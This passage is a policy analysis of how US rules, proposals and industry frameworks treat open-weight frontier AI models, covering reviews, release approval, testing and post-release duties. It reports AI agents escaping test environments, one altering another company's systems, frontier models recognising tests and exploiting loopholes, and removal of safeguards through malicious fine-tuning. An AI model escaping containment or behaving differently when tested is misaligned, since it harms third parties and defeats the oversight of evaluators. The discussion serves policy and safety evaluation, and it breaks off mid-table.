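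Most of what the public knows about the directive comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in how the story was told. But a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 was back online the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

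OpenAI soon had a similar experience, though without a formal order. On 26 June it limited access to GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and said the government had requested this. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps amount to government approval in practice, because companies now know what could happen if they refuse a request. Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points to two less overt pressures: the test for whether a model is covered is secret, so a developer has to approach the government to find out, and early access for trusted partners is commercially valuable.

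If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights in May, every downloaded copy would have kept working despite the directive. The Commerce Department might also have lacked the legal power to act, because American export rules generally don't cover technology that its owner has already published. The threat that makes the voluntary system effective is therefore much weaker for an open model, at least after release.

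### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the detailed framework for these voluntary reviews in early August and decided not to publish it. Companies saw it at a White House meeting where they could not scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Most public accounts therefore depend on what unnamed people remember.

On 4 August, the day of the meeting, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework apparently defines neither term clearly. The same sources said the document states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption. A day after the meeting, Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, added that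 officials had told companies they might later extend the framework to open models.

These reports agree, so the exemption is probably real, but their sources may have been the same few people at the same meeting. Attempts to get the document have mostly failed. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for it and received 132 pages of records in September. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry who was given a copy, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". In early November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

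If the reports are right, the exemption has no basis in the published order, which defines a covered model only by its hacking ability. The administration added the exemption in a private document and could remove it the same way, so an open-weight developer planning a training run for next year can't rely on it.

Some developers may not want an exemption. Fortune (2026) reported that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model for official testing, and that some feared customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. A bank might reasonably choose a model that officials have tested, even if an open one is just as safe.

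### The White House Accord

In September the White House tried an approach based on companies rather than on individual models. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on the 29th. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, each company promised four layers of control:

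1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the company's board that oversees all this and receives the reports.

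The accord is public, unlike the review framework. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes it at length, and none of the quoted passages distinguishes open models from closed ones. The commitments apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", so on a plain reading, Meta and Nvidia can't avoid them by publishing a model's weights.

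But Nvidia can carry out the first layer for Nemotron only during training and on its own servers, not for the copies that customers run themselves. Nvidia might also say that Nemotron 3 Ultra is too far behind the leading models to count as a frontier model. The quoted passages contain no definition that settles this.

The companies agreed to some dates when they met officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then. An auditor hired at the end of December would have at most a month to influence the standards it will audit against.

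Nobody can fine a company for missing a deadline in the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that it has no formal means of enforcement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common auditor or testing methods, so each company can pick its own. A public, written commitment may still have some force, because journalists and shareholders could compare it with a company's conduct if an auditor resigned or the company quietly dropped its board committee.

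Amazon has made no such commitment. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the September meeting but did not sign, and neither did Microsoft's chief executive, according to Hindustan Times. Amazon did join an earlier set of voluntary safety commitments, at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Of the rules described so far, only the EU's clearly apply to Ergo. The model is outside the accord because Amazon didn't sign, apparently outside the review framework because its weights are public, and probably outside the state laws because its training used too little computing power.

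### Sparing researchers

Supporters of exemptions argue that formal duties would discourage the people who benefit most from open models. A university group or a small company has no compliance department and may decide not to publish a useful model if publication brings legal work. The EU's lawmakers accepted a version of this argument, reasoning that open models help research and that publishing one already makes a good deal of information available.

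This is a good reason to exempt small developers, but not large ones such as Amazon and Nvidia. A threshold based on computing power or money would protect researchers more precisely than an exemption based on public weights. The EU uses both, since its exemption for open models doesn't cover those that pose systemic risk. The American framework has even less need of an exemption for researchers, because it reportedly covers only state-of-the-art models, which few universities could afford to train.

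Reviews burden large open developers mostly through delay and secrecy. According to the August reports, a review can last 30 days, during which a company has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. A company that develops a model with outside partners, as Nvidia does with Nemotron, would have to shut most of them out during the review. A month's delay also matters commercially when the leading closed models can extend their lead by several points in that time. But closed developers face the same delay, so it is a stronger reason to speed up the review than to exempt open models.

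### Whether a review would be futile

A second argument is that reviewing an open model achieves nothing because users can remove its safeguards. Official approval of the original could then mislead people about the altered versions.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued against the exemption in August in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). He accepts that people can strip an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. He describes a researcher at the non-profit CivAI who asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. But he says customers can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them or distilling them into new ones. In his view, the possibility of removal doesn't justify leaving safeguards out.

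The comparison with closed models is the weakest part of his reply, because a closed developer controls its own fine-tuning service. Distillation leaves the original model and its safeguards unchanged and produces a separate, usually weaker model. Fine-tuning through a service and distillation are both real problems, but neither makes a closed model as easy to alter as an open one.

MacCarthy is more convincing about ordinary use. Most people who download a model don't want to remove its safeguards, and an AI agent can cause damage while trying to do what its user asked. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Cybersecurity researchers said that the open-weight Kimi K3 also got out of its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's site. A review could find such behaviour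 before release, and the developer could correct it for everyone who runs the model unmodified.

Meta was then planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the framework as reported, Muse Spark 1.2 would avoid a review that its closed predecessor could have faced, only because Meta chose to release it differently. MacCarthy argues that this business decision does not remove the risk. It also makes the risk harder to correct, so a reviewer has more reason to look at the open version first.

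The futility argument also depends on the reviewer looking only at the model's safeguards. A reviewer could instead remove them and measure what the model can do, much as OpenAI did before it published GPT-OSS. The results would also apply to altered copies, at least until someone improved the model considerably.

A review has little force if nobody can act on a bad result. MacCarthy would let the government ban models that fail. His opponents say a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, because the weights spread around the world within minutes. He answers that most people get open models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and an American ban can apply to both. A criminal could still find a copy elsewhere, but with more effort and less certainty about what the file contains. A ban would probably deter amateurs and slow the spread of altered versions.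 It would do much less against a foreign government, and MacCarthy thinks the answer there is cooperation with other countries, especially China.

### Duties that an open model can't meet

Some rules would amount to a ban if lawmakers applied them to open models. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers, which no developer can do for downloaded copies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill effectively exempts open models because it covers only hosted ones. He understands why supporters of open models worry that Congress might later broaden the definition to include them.

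Exempting open models from that duty makes sense if the alternative is to prohibit every open model above a certain size. But this doesn't justify exempting them from testing or incident reporting, which open developers can manage.

Some critics called the FRONTIER Act a threat to open source because a future official might use its powers aggressively. Mowshowitz argued in response that no law can deal with catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, and also let anyone create and publish any open model regardless of what the government decides.

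He is clearly right about a model that can guide an ordinary person through making a dangerous virus from materials that nobody controls. If the law guarantees the developer's right to publish such a model, the government can punish people who misuse it but can't keep it from them. A prison sentence would not deter someone willing to die in an attack.

The claim is too strong if dealing with a risk means reducing it by a useful amount. The June executive order contains several measures that would work whichever model an attacker used. It sets up a clearing house to find software flaws and distribute fixes, tries to get defensive tools to rural hospitals, small banks and local utilities, and makes prosecuting AI-assisted hacking a priority. Suppose an open release created a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, and faster repairs prevented nine out of ten such attacks. The remaining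 chance would be 0.1% a year, without the government having blocked the release. Whether that is low enough depends on how much damage an attack would do and how many similar models follow.

Another possibility is a liability law, which could let a developer publish whatever it likes but make it pay for foreseeable harm. This might make Nvidia or Amazon hesitate before releasing a dangerous model, since either could lose billions. It would have less effect on a small company that could not pay for a disaster.

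A government can therefore do a good deal about hacking without the power to stop a release. Mowshowitz's choice is harder to avoid for biological weapons, where defences are slower. Even there, a government could limit blocking to the few open models that cross a measured threshold for dangerous ability, but it would have to give up the promise never to block one.

Supporters of open models still have good reason to fear how officials might use such a power. In June the government cut off Anthropic's customers from two models within hours, and Anthropic says it had received no written details of the problem. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require public disclosure and access to the courts whenever an administration restricts a model, explicitly including open ones. Those protections would help an open developer more than the present exemption does, because officials can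 withdraw it without telling anyone.

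## Testing and approval before weights are published

No American AI law now in force requires developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Several proposals would let officials stop a release or a training run, but they seem to be designed mainly for hosted models. An approval process for open weights needs to use a stricter test and make fewer mistakes, because officials have only one chance to stop a release.

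### From application to decision

A full procedure for open models can be pieced together from several bills and frameworks, though no single proposal sets one out. Suppose a company has finished training a model and wants to publish it.

The company would first submit the model and whatever the testers need to examine it. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, the Department of Energy could ask for the code, the training data, the weights and details of the architecture, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill counts an open-source release as deployment, and a developer that deployed a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. A company that plans to publish its weights has less reason than OpenAI to object to handing them over. But if the government then refuses to allow the release, there is one more copy of the weights that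 somebody could steal.

That bill requires testing but not approval. Under the text on congress.wiki, a developer may deploy its model as long as it takes part in the testing and supplies the required materials, so it could apparently publish the weights even after an alarming result.

Dario Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outside companies to run the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If developers choose and pay their own testers, they may pick the most lenient. A policy framework that Anthropic published in June would counter this by rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

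The American government may not have enough skilled people for this work. Its main testing centre has stopped publishing research, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that institutions able to evaluate frontier AI still have to be created. A proposal described in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would use federally funded research centres that already work on AI and cybersecurity, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The centres would also need hardware, since running Kimi K3 takes about sixteen data-centre chips and fine-tuning it takes more.

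Testing closed models first would spread out the work. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, advised the government to encourage audits of the most capable closed models, and to require audits where it had the authority, because those models show what open ones will be able to do later. Testers could develop their methods in the months before open models catch up, so they wouldn't start from nothing when an open developer applies.

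The testers' report should say what the model can do, how much that adds to existing models, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Officials then have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They could choose between four outcomes:

- Publish. The company may release the weights to everyone.
- Delay. The company waits while testers investigate further or defenders prepare. This makes most sense for hacking, because software companies can use the time to fix flaws that the model has found.
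- Give the weights to vetted users. Selected researchers and businesses get copies under contract. Any of them could leak the file, as somebody did with Meta's first LLaMA model.
- Keep the model hosted. The company may sell access but not publish. This would cost Amazon less than Nvidia, because Amazon already has Bedrock.

An open developer needs to know the criteria for approval before it starts training. If officials tell a hosted developer that its model gives out too much information about viruses, it can add a filter and launch a few weeks later, but an open developer may have to retrain its model on different data. The current voluntary review uses a classified test and an unpublished framework. Leicht's *Locked Down* treats both as part of a wider drift towards controlled information and concentrated power. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the test questions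 could train its model on them. But officials could still publish which abilities they test and which results would lead to a refusal.

### Testing what others could turn the model into

In an ordinary safety test, testers ask a model for help with something dangerous and record how often it refuses and how good its answers are. This is a fair test of a hosted model, because customers get the same safeguards, but users of an open-weight model can remove them.

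Tse and colleagues regard ordinary tests as a lower bound on what an open model can do. To get closer to the true limit, testers have to modify the model themselves, most obviously by fine-tuning it, but also by editing individual weights, merging it with another model, or compressing it in ways that damage its safeguards. Auditors need the weights and access to the model's internal calculations to try all this. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards grows as models get larger, so ordinary tests are more misleading for larger models.

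OpenAI ran the best-known early test of this kind on GPT-OSS, using a method its researchers called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it in a programming environment on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method and recommended changes, many of which OpenAI adopted.

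Even after this training, GPT-OSS did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" level of dangerous capability in its safety rules. The modified GPT-OSS was therefore below that level too.

This test was a much better basis for a release than a count of refusals, because OpenAI had more skill and computing power than almost any criminal and had tried to make its own model dangerous. But the "worst case" was the worst that one team managed in a limited time. After publication, other people can keep trying for years, with better training methods and tools. OpenAI also developed the model, tested it and judged the results, and it wanted to release the model.

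So far, the study has mainly influenced guidance rather than law. Tse and colleagues now recommend tests under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before any open release at the frontier. They add that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison of the new model with existing ones, which was the most useful part of OpenAI's study. The American and British tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability included that comparison, but neither government could have made Moonshot wait for the results.

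A test can also give misleading results because the model behaves differently when tested. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Malicious fine-tuning probably reduces this problem, because it rewards the model for succeeding at the dangerous task and so makes holding back harder, but it doesn't help if the testers choose the wrong tasks.

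Companies can game evaluations too. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that mandatory tests and risk reports would do much to constrain a developer that wanted to satisfy only the letter of the law. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. Written reports are the easiest to game, and an outside team with access to the weights is harder to fool. Publishing the weights also helps a little, because anyone can then repeat the tests and expose a developer that cheated, though by that point the authority can punish the company but can't get the weights back.

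Even an honest test result goes out of date. Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again after any important change to the training data, the later stages of training, the model's ability to use tools, or the release plan. A company that had passed a test for a hosted launch would therefore need a new one before publishing the weights.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is written for developers, and it tries to turn such results into a decision about release. Its "red lines" are unacceptable outcomes, and its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger safety measures. To judge how close an open model is to them, a developer looks at four dimensions together:

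| Dimension | What the developer considers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people will use the model, and who oversees that use | Anyone can run it anywhere, often with no oversight |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Everyone gets access at once, including people the developer would have turned away |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without extra safeguards | The developer has to assess what a well-funded team could get out of it |
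| Societal resilience | How much harm society can prevent or recover from | Defenders can adapt the model too |

A model crosses a threshold when the first three factors together create more risk than the fourth can offset. Publishing the weights makes the first two worse, so Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

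The second dimension covers four groups, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to well-resourced actors with skills and computers comparable to the developer's. Even if only experts could unlock a danger, the developer can't dismiss it, because those experts can share the altered model with everyone else.

The fourth dimension is hard to apply because resilience differs between countries. By this reasoning, the same model could be acceptable in a country that patches its software quickly and unacceptable in one that doesn't. But published weights are available in both, and attackers can choose the weakest target, so a developer that assessed only its home market would underestimate the risk.

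After weighing all four dimensions, the developer puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, it publishes the weights, provided the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that others have maliciously altered. In the yellow zone, it restricts or stages the release. In the red zone, it suspends the release until it has reassessed the model. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only measures elsewhere in society can reduce the harm.

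Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered broader access through its own service. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, and could have decided to withhold them at any point before publication.

One weakness of the framework as a basis for law is that it asks for an overall judgement across the four dimensions rather than a separate test for each, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones. A company can tolerate that inconsistency, but a court reviewing a refusal would want a more definite standard.

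The other weakness is that the amount of testing depends partly on how far a model is behind the best closed models. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive tests and an outside audit for an open model that beats the best closed models, and only light measures for one well behind them. This saves effort, but closed models keep improving, so an open model could trail the best of them by a wide margin in 2027 and still be more capable than any model from 2025. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network when it was well behind the best closed models at hacking.

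*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan and colleagues, July 2025) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed, and proposes tiers of release that depend on how safe a developer can show its model to be. Both proposals would let a developer give some people access without giving everyone the weights, but they differ on what to do when the evidence is unclear. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only with credible evidence that its risks can be effectively reduced. Tse and colleagues ask the developer to weigh the added risk against the added benefit, and accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. If nobody can tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon, Özcan and colleagues would keep the weights private, while a developer following Tse and colleagues might publish them because the benefits to researchers are clearer than the danger.

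Özcan and colleagues also separate the people who build models from the safety institutes and oversight bodies that assess them and the governments that enforce the rules. They point out that one company can publish, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A voluntary framework can't prevent this. Z.ai's caution with GLM-5.3 delayed it somewhat but did not slow a less careful competitor.

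### How long a mistake lasts

A simple calculation illustrates how much more careful a regulator would need to be with open models, though nobody has measured the numbers it uses.

Suppose the tests miss a dangerous ability, and a developer hosting the model would notice the abuse and stop it after 30 days. If the weights were published instead, people could misuse the ability for 720 days, until defences catch up, which is 24 times as long.

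If a rival would publish an equally capable open model after 180 days anyway, the first release adds only 180 days of exposure, because people could then misuse the rival's model instead. That is six times the hosted model's 30 days.

The regulator can use these figures to decide how often its tests may fail. Say it accepts a miss rate of 12% for hosted models, which means that it wrongly clears 12 of every 100 dangerous models. Each dangerous model that a developer submits then leads to an average of 0.12 × 30 = 3.6 days of exposure. To keep the average for open models equally low, the regulator has to lower the miss rate:

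acceptable miss rate = 3.6 / days of exposure per missed danger

| Release | Days of exposure per missed danger | Compared with hosted | Acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 30 | 1 | 12% |
| Open, no rival | 720 | 24 | 0.5% |
| Open, rival after 180 days | 180 | 6 | 2% |
| Hosted for 90 days, then open, no rival | 186 | 6.2 | 1.9% |

The last row shows a staged release, on the assumption that 80% of missed dangers come to light while the model is still hosted, and that the developer stops each of them after 30 days and doesn't publish the weights. The other 20% last through the 90 hosted days and the 720 days after publication, so the average duration of a missed danger is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 810 = 186 days. On these assumptions, the regulator can tolerate almost four times as many mistakes with 90 days of hosting as with an immediate release. The 80% is optimistic for dangers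 that appear only after someone has altered the weights, because customers of a hosted model can't alter them.

A regulator would also find it very hard to prove that its tests met the stricter standard. To be 95% confident that the tests miss fewer than 12% of dangerous models, it could try them on 24 models that it knew to be dangerous and catch every one. For 2% it would need about 150 such models, and for 0.5% about 600, which is more than it will have. It would instead have to leave a margin by refusing open models at a score where it would still allow a hosted one. This is a practical argument for the lower thresholds that Tse and colleagues recommend, although the regulator would then also refuse some models that would have done no harm.

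This calculation depends heavily on the rival. For an American company about to publish a model at the frontier, 180 days is a plausible guess, since ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones. A model like Nemotron 3 Ultra is much weaker than Kimi, which a rival has already published. The added exposure from publishing such a model is close to zero, so a regulator could clear it quickly.

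But the rival's release date depends partly on what American companies do. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would lag by 13 to 14 months if they could not follow closely behind American ones, for example by training on American models' outputs. If the rival took 13.5 months, or about 405 days, the open release would add 13.5 times the exposure of a hosted one, and the acceptable miss rate would fall to 0.9%. Discounting for rivals also means that no company is held responsible for some of the harm. The first company answers for only 180 days because a second will follow, and the second answers for none because the first has already published, which leaves 540 days that neither answers for.

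Companies object that every week of review gives competitors time to catch up. A staged release does less harm, because the developer can sell access to the model during the trial. Customers who insist on having the weights would have to wait, and some would choose a Chinese model instead. ChinaTalk argues that when American labs hold back new models, Chinese labs have fewer new ones to learn from, so longer release delays would probably preserve the American lead. That would help a company whose model is worth copying, but it would do little for an open developer that is trying to catch up with Kimi.

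### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for companies with models at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains its five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks before public release, and also when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. They disclose serious incidents.
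2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit the models. If the risk to society is unacceptable, the authorities can block training, internal use or release under clear procedures.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the access of an employee.
4. A developer waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much stronger model to improve the next generation. The authority can extend the wait.
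5. Models above certain levels of ability have to meet matching standards of safety and security, and the authorities can block training or deployment if they don't.

In this account, the principles don't mention open models, so they would presumably apply to any model that is capable enough. Developers would not need permission for every release, but the authorities could veto one. A law based on these principles would need to make developers of open models wait for the test results before publishing, because a veto after release works only for hosted models.

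The fourth principle also fits open models badly. It is meant to give people time to study a new model before developers use it to build a stronger one. If a company published its weights on the day it finished training, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days to use its own model this way, while laboratories in other countries could start at once. To prevent this, lawmakers would also have to delay publication.

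The fifth could amount to a ban on publishing weights. If the "security" required at some level of model ability includes protecting the weights from theft, no company can meet the standard and also publish them. Lawmakers could reasonably want such a ban for the most dangerous models, but they should adopt it openly rather than as a side effect of a rule about theft.

This framework would burden Anthropic's open competitors more than a disclosure law does, though Amodei denies that the company wants to protect its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Anthropic is following part of its own advice, but the wait it is testing is 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. Mowshowitz supports the plan for evaluators inside companies but says the labs have not given them full employee-like access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.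 An open developer has just as many secrets until publication reduces them.

### Controls on training and internal use

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concentrates on what companies do before release. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options for slowing American development:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing to serve customers;
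- minimum shares of computing for serving customers (70%, for example) and for safety research whose code and results the company publishes (25%);
- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine;
- a limit on the total risk a company may create, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors to estimate it.

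The outline of these options doesn't mention open weights, but each would affect open developers differently. With the example percentages, the second option leaves 5% of a company's computing for everything else, including training more capable models. Amazon could count the computing it uses to serve Ergo to customers on Bedrock towards the 70%. Nvidia would find it harder to reach the 70%, because people mostly run Nemotron on computers Nvidia doesn't own. A rule meant to slow training could therefore push companies towards hosting their models themselves.

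The nine-month rule has the same problem as Amodei's wait, since a published model is available to everyone who wants to automate research with it. The risk limit raises another difficulty, because an open developer would keep adding to its total as long as people used the model. It would therefore have to count the risk of future months before publishing, whereas a hosted developer that goes over the limit can switch its model off and be back under it the next month.

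Lifland and colleagues think a well-run risk limit would be the best of the four, but warn that it is less robust to an incompetent or hostile government because risk estimates are subjective. They call all their proposals tentative.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and a further approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Some violations could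 bring up to 20 years in prison.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, doesn't mention open models, but its definition of superintelligence would affect them more than hosted ones. The definition includes any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the prohibited abilities. Anyone with the weights can modify an open model, so its developer would have to show that no easy modification would give it those abilities. OpenAI ran a similar test on GPT-OSS, but under the bill, a developer who got the answer wrong could face prison.

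The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Reason argues that the sponsors' own description of current models would make today's frontier AI illegal. The ban on possession matters most for open weights. A user of a hosted model has no copy of it, but someone who downloaded a model last year could be breaking the law by keeping the file.

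### Permission before training

The proposals differ most for a company that has yet to train the model it wants to publish:

| Proposal | Are open models named? | What a company would face before training |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, an open-source release counts as deployment | No permission to train, but a duty to take part in testing before release |
| Amodei's five principles | Not in the list of principles | A risk assessment, and a possible veto |
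| AI Futures Project's four options | Not in the outline of the options | A pause, limits on computing or research, or a risk limit |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Not in the sponsors' summary | A pause, then authorisation to develop the model |

A developer that hosts its model knows most of what it needs to know once it has a permit to train, because it can adjust the safeguards later. An open developer also needs to know whether it may publish the weights. If training costs $100 million and the authority refuses three out of ten finished models, a company that can't earn anything from a hosted version would spend an average of $143 million on training for every model it publishes. Nvidia could afford that, but a smaller developer might decide not to train an open model at all.

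The authority can't promise approval in advance, since nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do. It could publish the limits for an open release when it grants the permit, and promise not to tighten them for that model without new evidence. It could also ask for changes while they are still easy to make. Filtering dangerous biological information out of the training data is the most durable safeguard known for open models, and a developer has to do it before or during training. For open models, the need to apply this safeguard early is a stronger reason for an early review than the risk that somebody steals the finished weights.

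Dean Ball opposes this kind of licensing. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that the risks of general-purpose AI are too varied for one body modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. He would leave much of the checking of safety claims to private organisations. His objection is strong against a permit for every advanced model that covers every kind of risk. It is weaker against a veto for only biological weapons and serious hacking, with published limits and a right of appeal, because the authority would have far less to judge.

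Approval could also encourage open releases. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting leading labs from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the labs would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American releases, which now come irregularly. The labs would have a reason to prepare their models for the tests, but evaluators might find it harder to reject a model that the labs and the government had promised to the public.

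A strong approval law is unlikely soon. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat agreed, supporters would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and for provisions attached to bills that Congress has to pass.

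## Duties after publication and who could carry them out

Congress is more likely to require incident reporting than approval before release. Reporting is one of several duties that last as long as people use a model, along with watching for misuse, correcting faults, suspending a dangerous model and keeping its weights secure. A developer that hosts its model can do all of this from its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, it depends on other companies that store or run copies: repositories such as Hugging Face, clouds that rent out the model, developers that fine-tune it and businesses that build products on it.

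### Watching for misuse and reporting incidents

A developer that publishes its weights can still monitor its own hosted service, if it has one, but it may learn little from doing so. Amazon can check Bedrock requests automatically as they pass through, but it promises not to store them. If it learned in March that someone had used Ergo in January to plan an attack, it would have no record of the conversation.

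The developer has to rely on indirect signs to monitor copies elsewhere. Tse and colleagues suggest looking at abuse of similar hosted models, altered versions posted publicly and warnings shared between companies. A developer can also put a fingerprint in the weights before release, for example by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. If a website's chatbot gives that answer, it probably runs on the model or a modified version of it. This tells the developer where a copy is running but not how people use it, and the developer can't query a copy on a private machine. Further training may also remove the fingerprint.

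Businesses that deploy the model can notice problems more easily than its developer because they have the logs, but they may not have to tell anyone. The 15-day reporting deadline in California's SB 53 starts when the developer discovers an incident, and an open developer may learn of one months later from the news, or may never learn of it. SB 53 partly makes up for this by letting members of the public report incidents to the state.

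Lawmakers could extend the reporting duty to large hosts and businesses that deploy frontier models. Their reports would need to identify the exact file involved. This is easy for an unmodified copy, because its hash, a short code calculated from the file, is the same as the original's. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so a hash can't match a fine-tuned version to the original.

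### Correcting faults and protecting the files

A developer can publish a corrected model, and hosts can switch their customers to it at once. Anyone who fine-tuned the old version has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on the new one. Many programs fetch a model from Hugging Face by name, so a developer that puts the corrected file under the old name reaches everyone who downloads it after that. But careful businesses often set their software to use one exact version, to keep their product from changing unexpectedly. They will miss the correction unless somebody warns them.

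The repository could do that if it knew who had downloaded the model. Hugging Face lets developers require users to log in and accept terms before downloading a model, and Tse and colleagues expect identity checks to shift from developers to such platforms. Attackers can also learn from a public warning what to try on old copies. Software companies have the same problem, but many can install a fix on their users' machines automatically.

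Security duties change more than the others. Nobody can keep a published file secret, and SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect their weights only when those weights are unreleased. Theft of unreleased weights still matters because they may include a more dangerous version of the public model, such as one trained to be harmful for a safety test, or one that still has the virology module the developer deleted before publication.

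The developer also has to make sure people download the genuine file. If an attacker took over Amazon's account on Hugging Face and replaced Ergo with a version containing a hidden flaw, businesses could install it without noticing. A developer can prevent much of this by signing its files cryptographically, provided users check the signature. The repository has to protect developers' accounts, and the July break-in at Hugging Face shows that the risk is real.

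### Suspending a model that people have downloaded

Suppose the FRONTIER Act were law and covered Ergo, and the Commerce Secretary used the emergency power in it to suspend the model. The effect would differ from one copy to the next:

| Copies | Who could stop them | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
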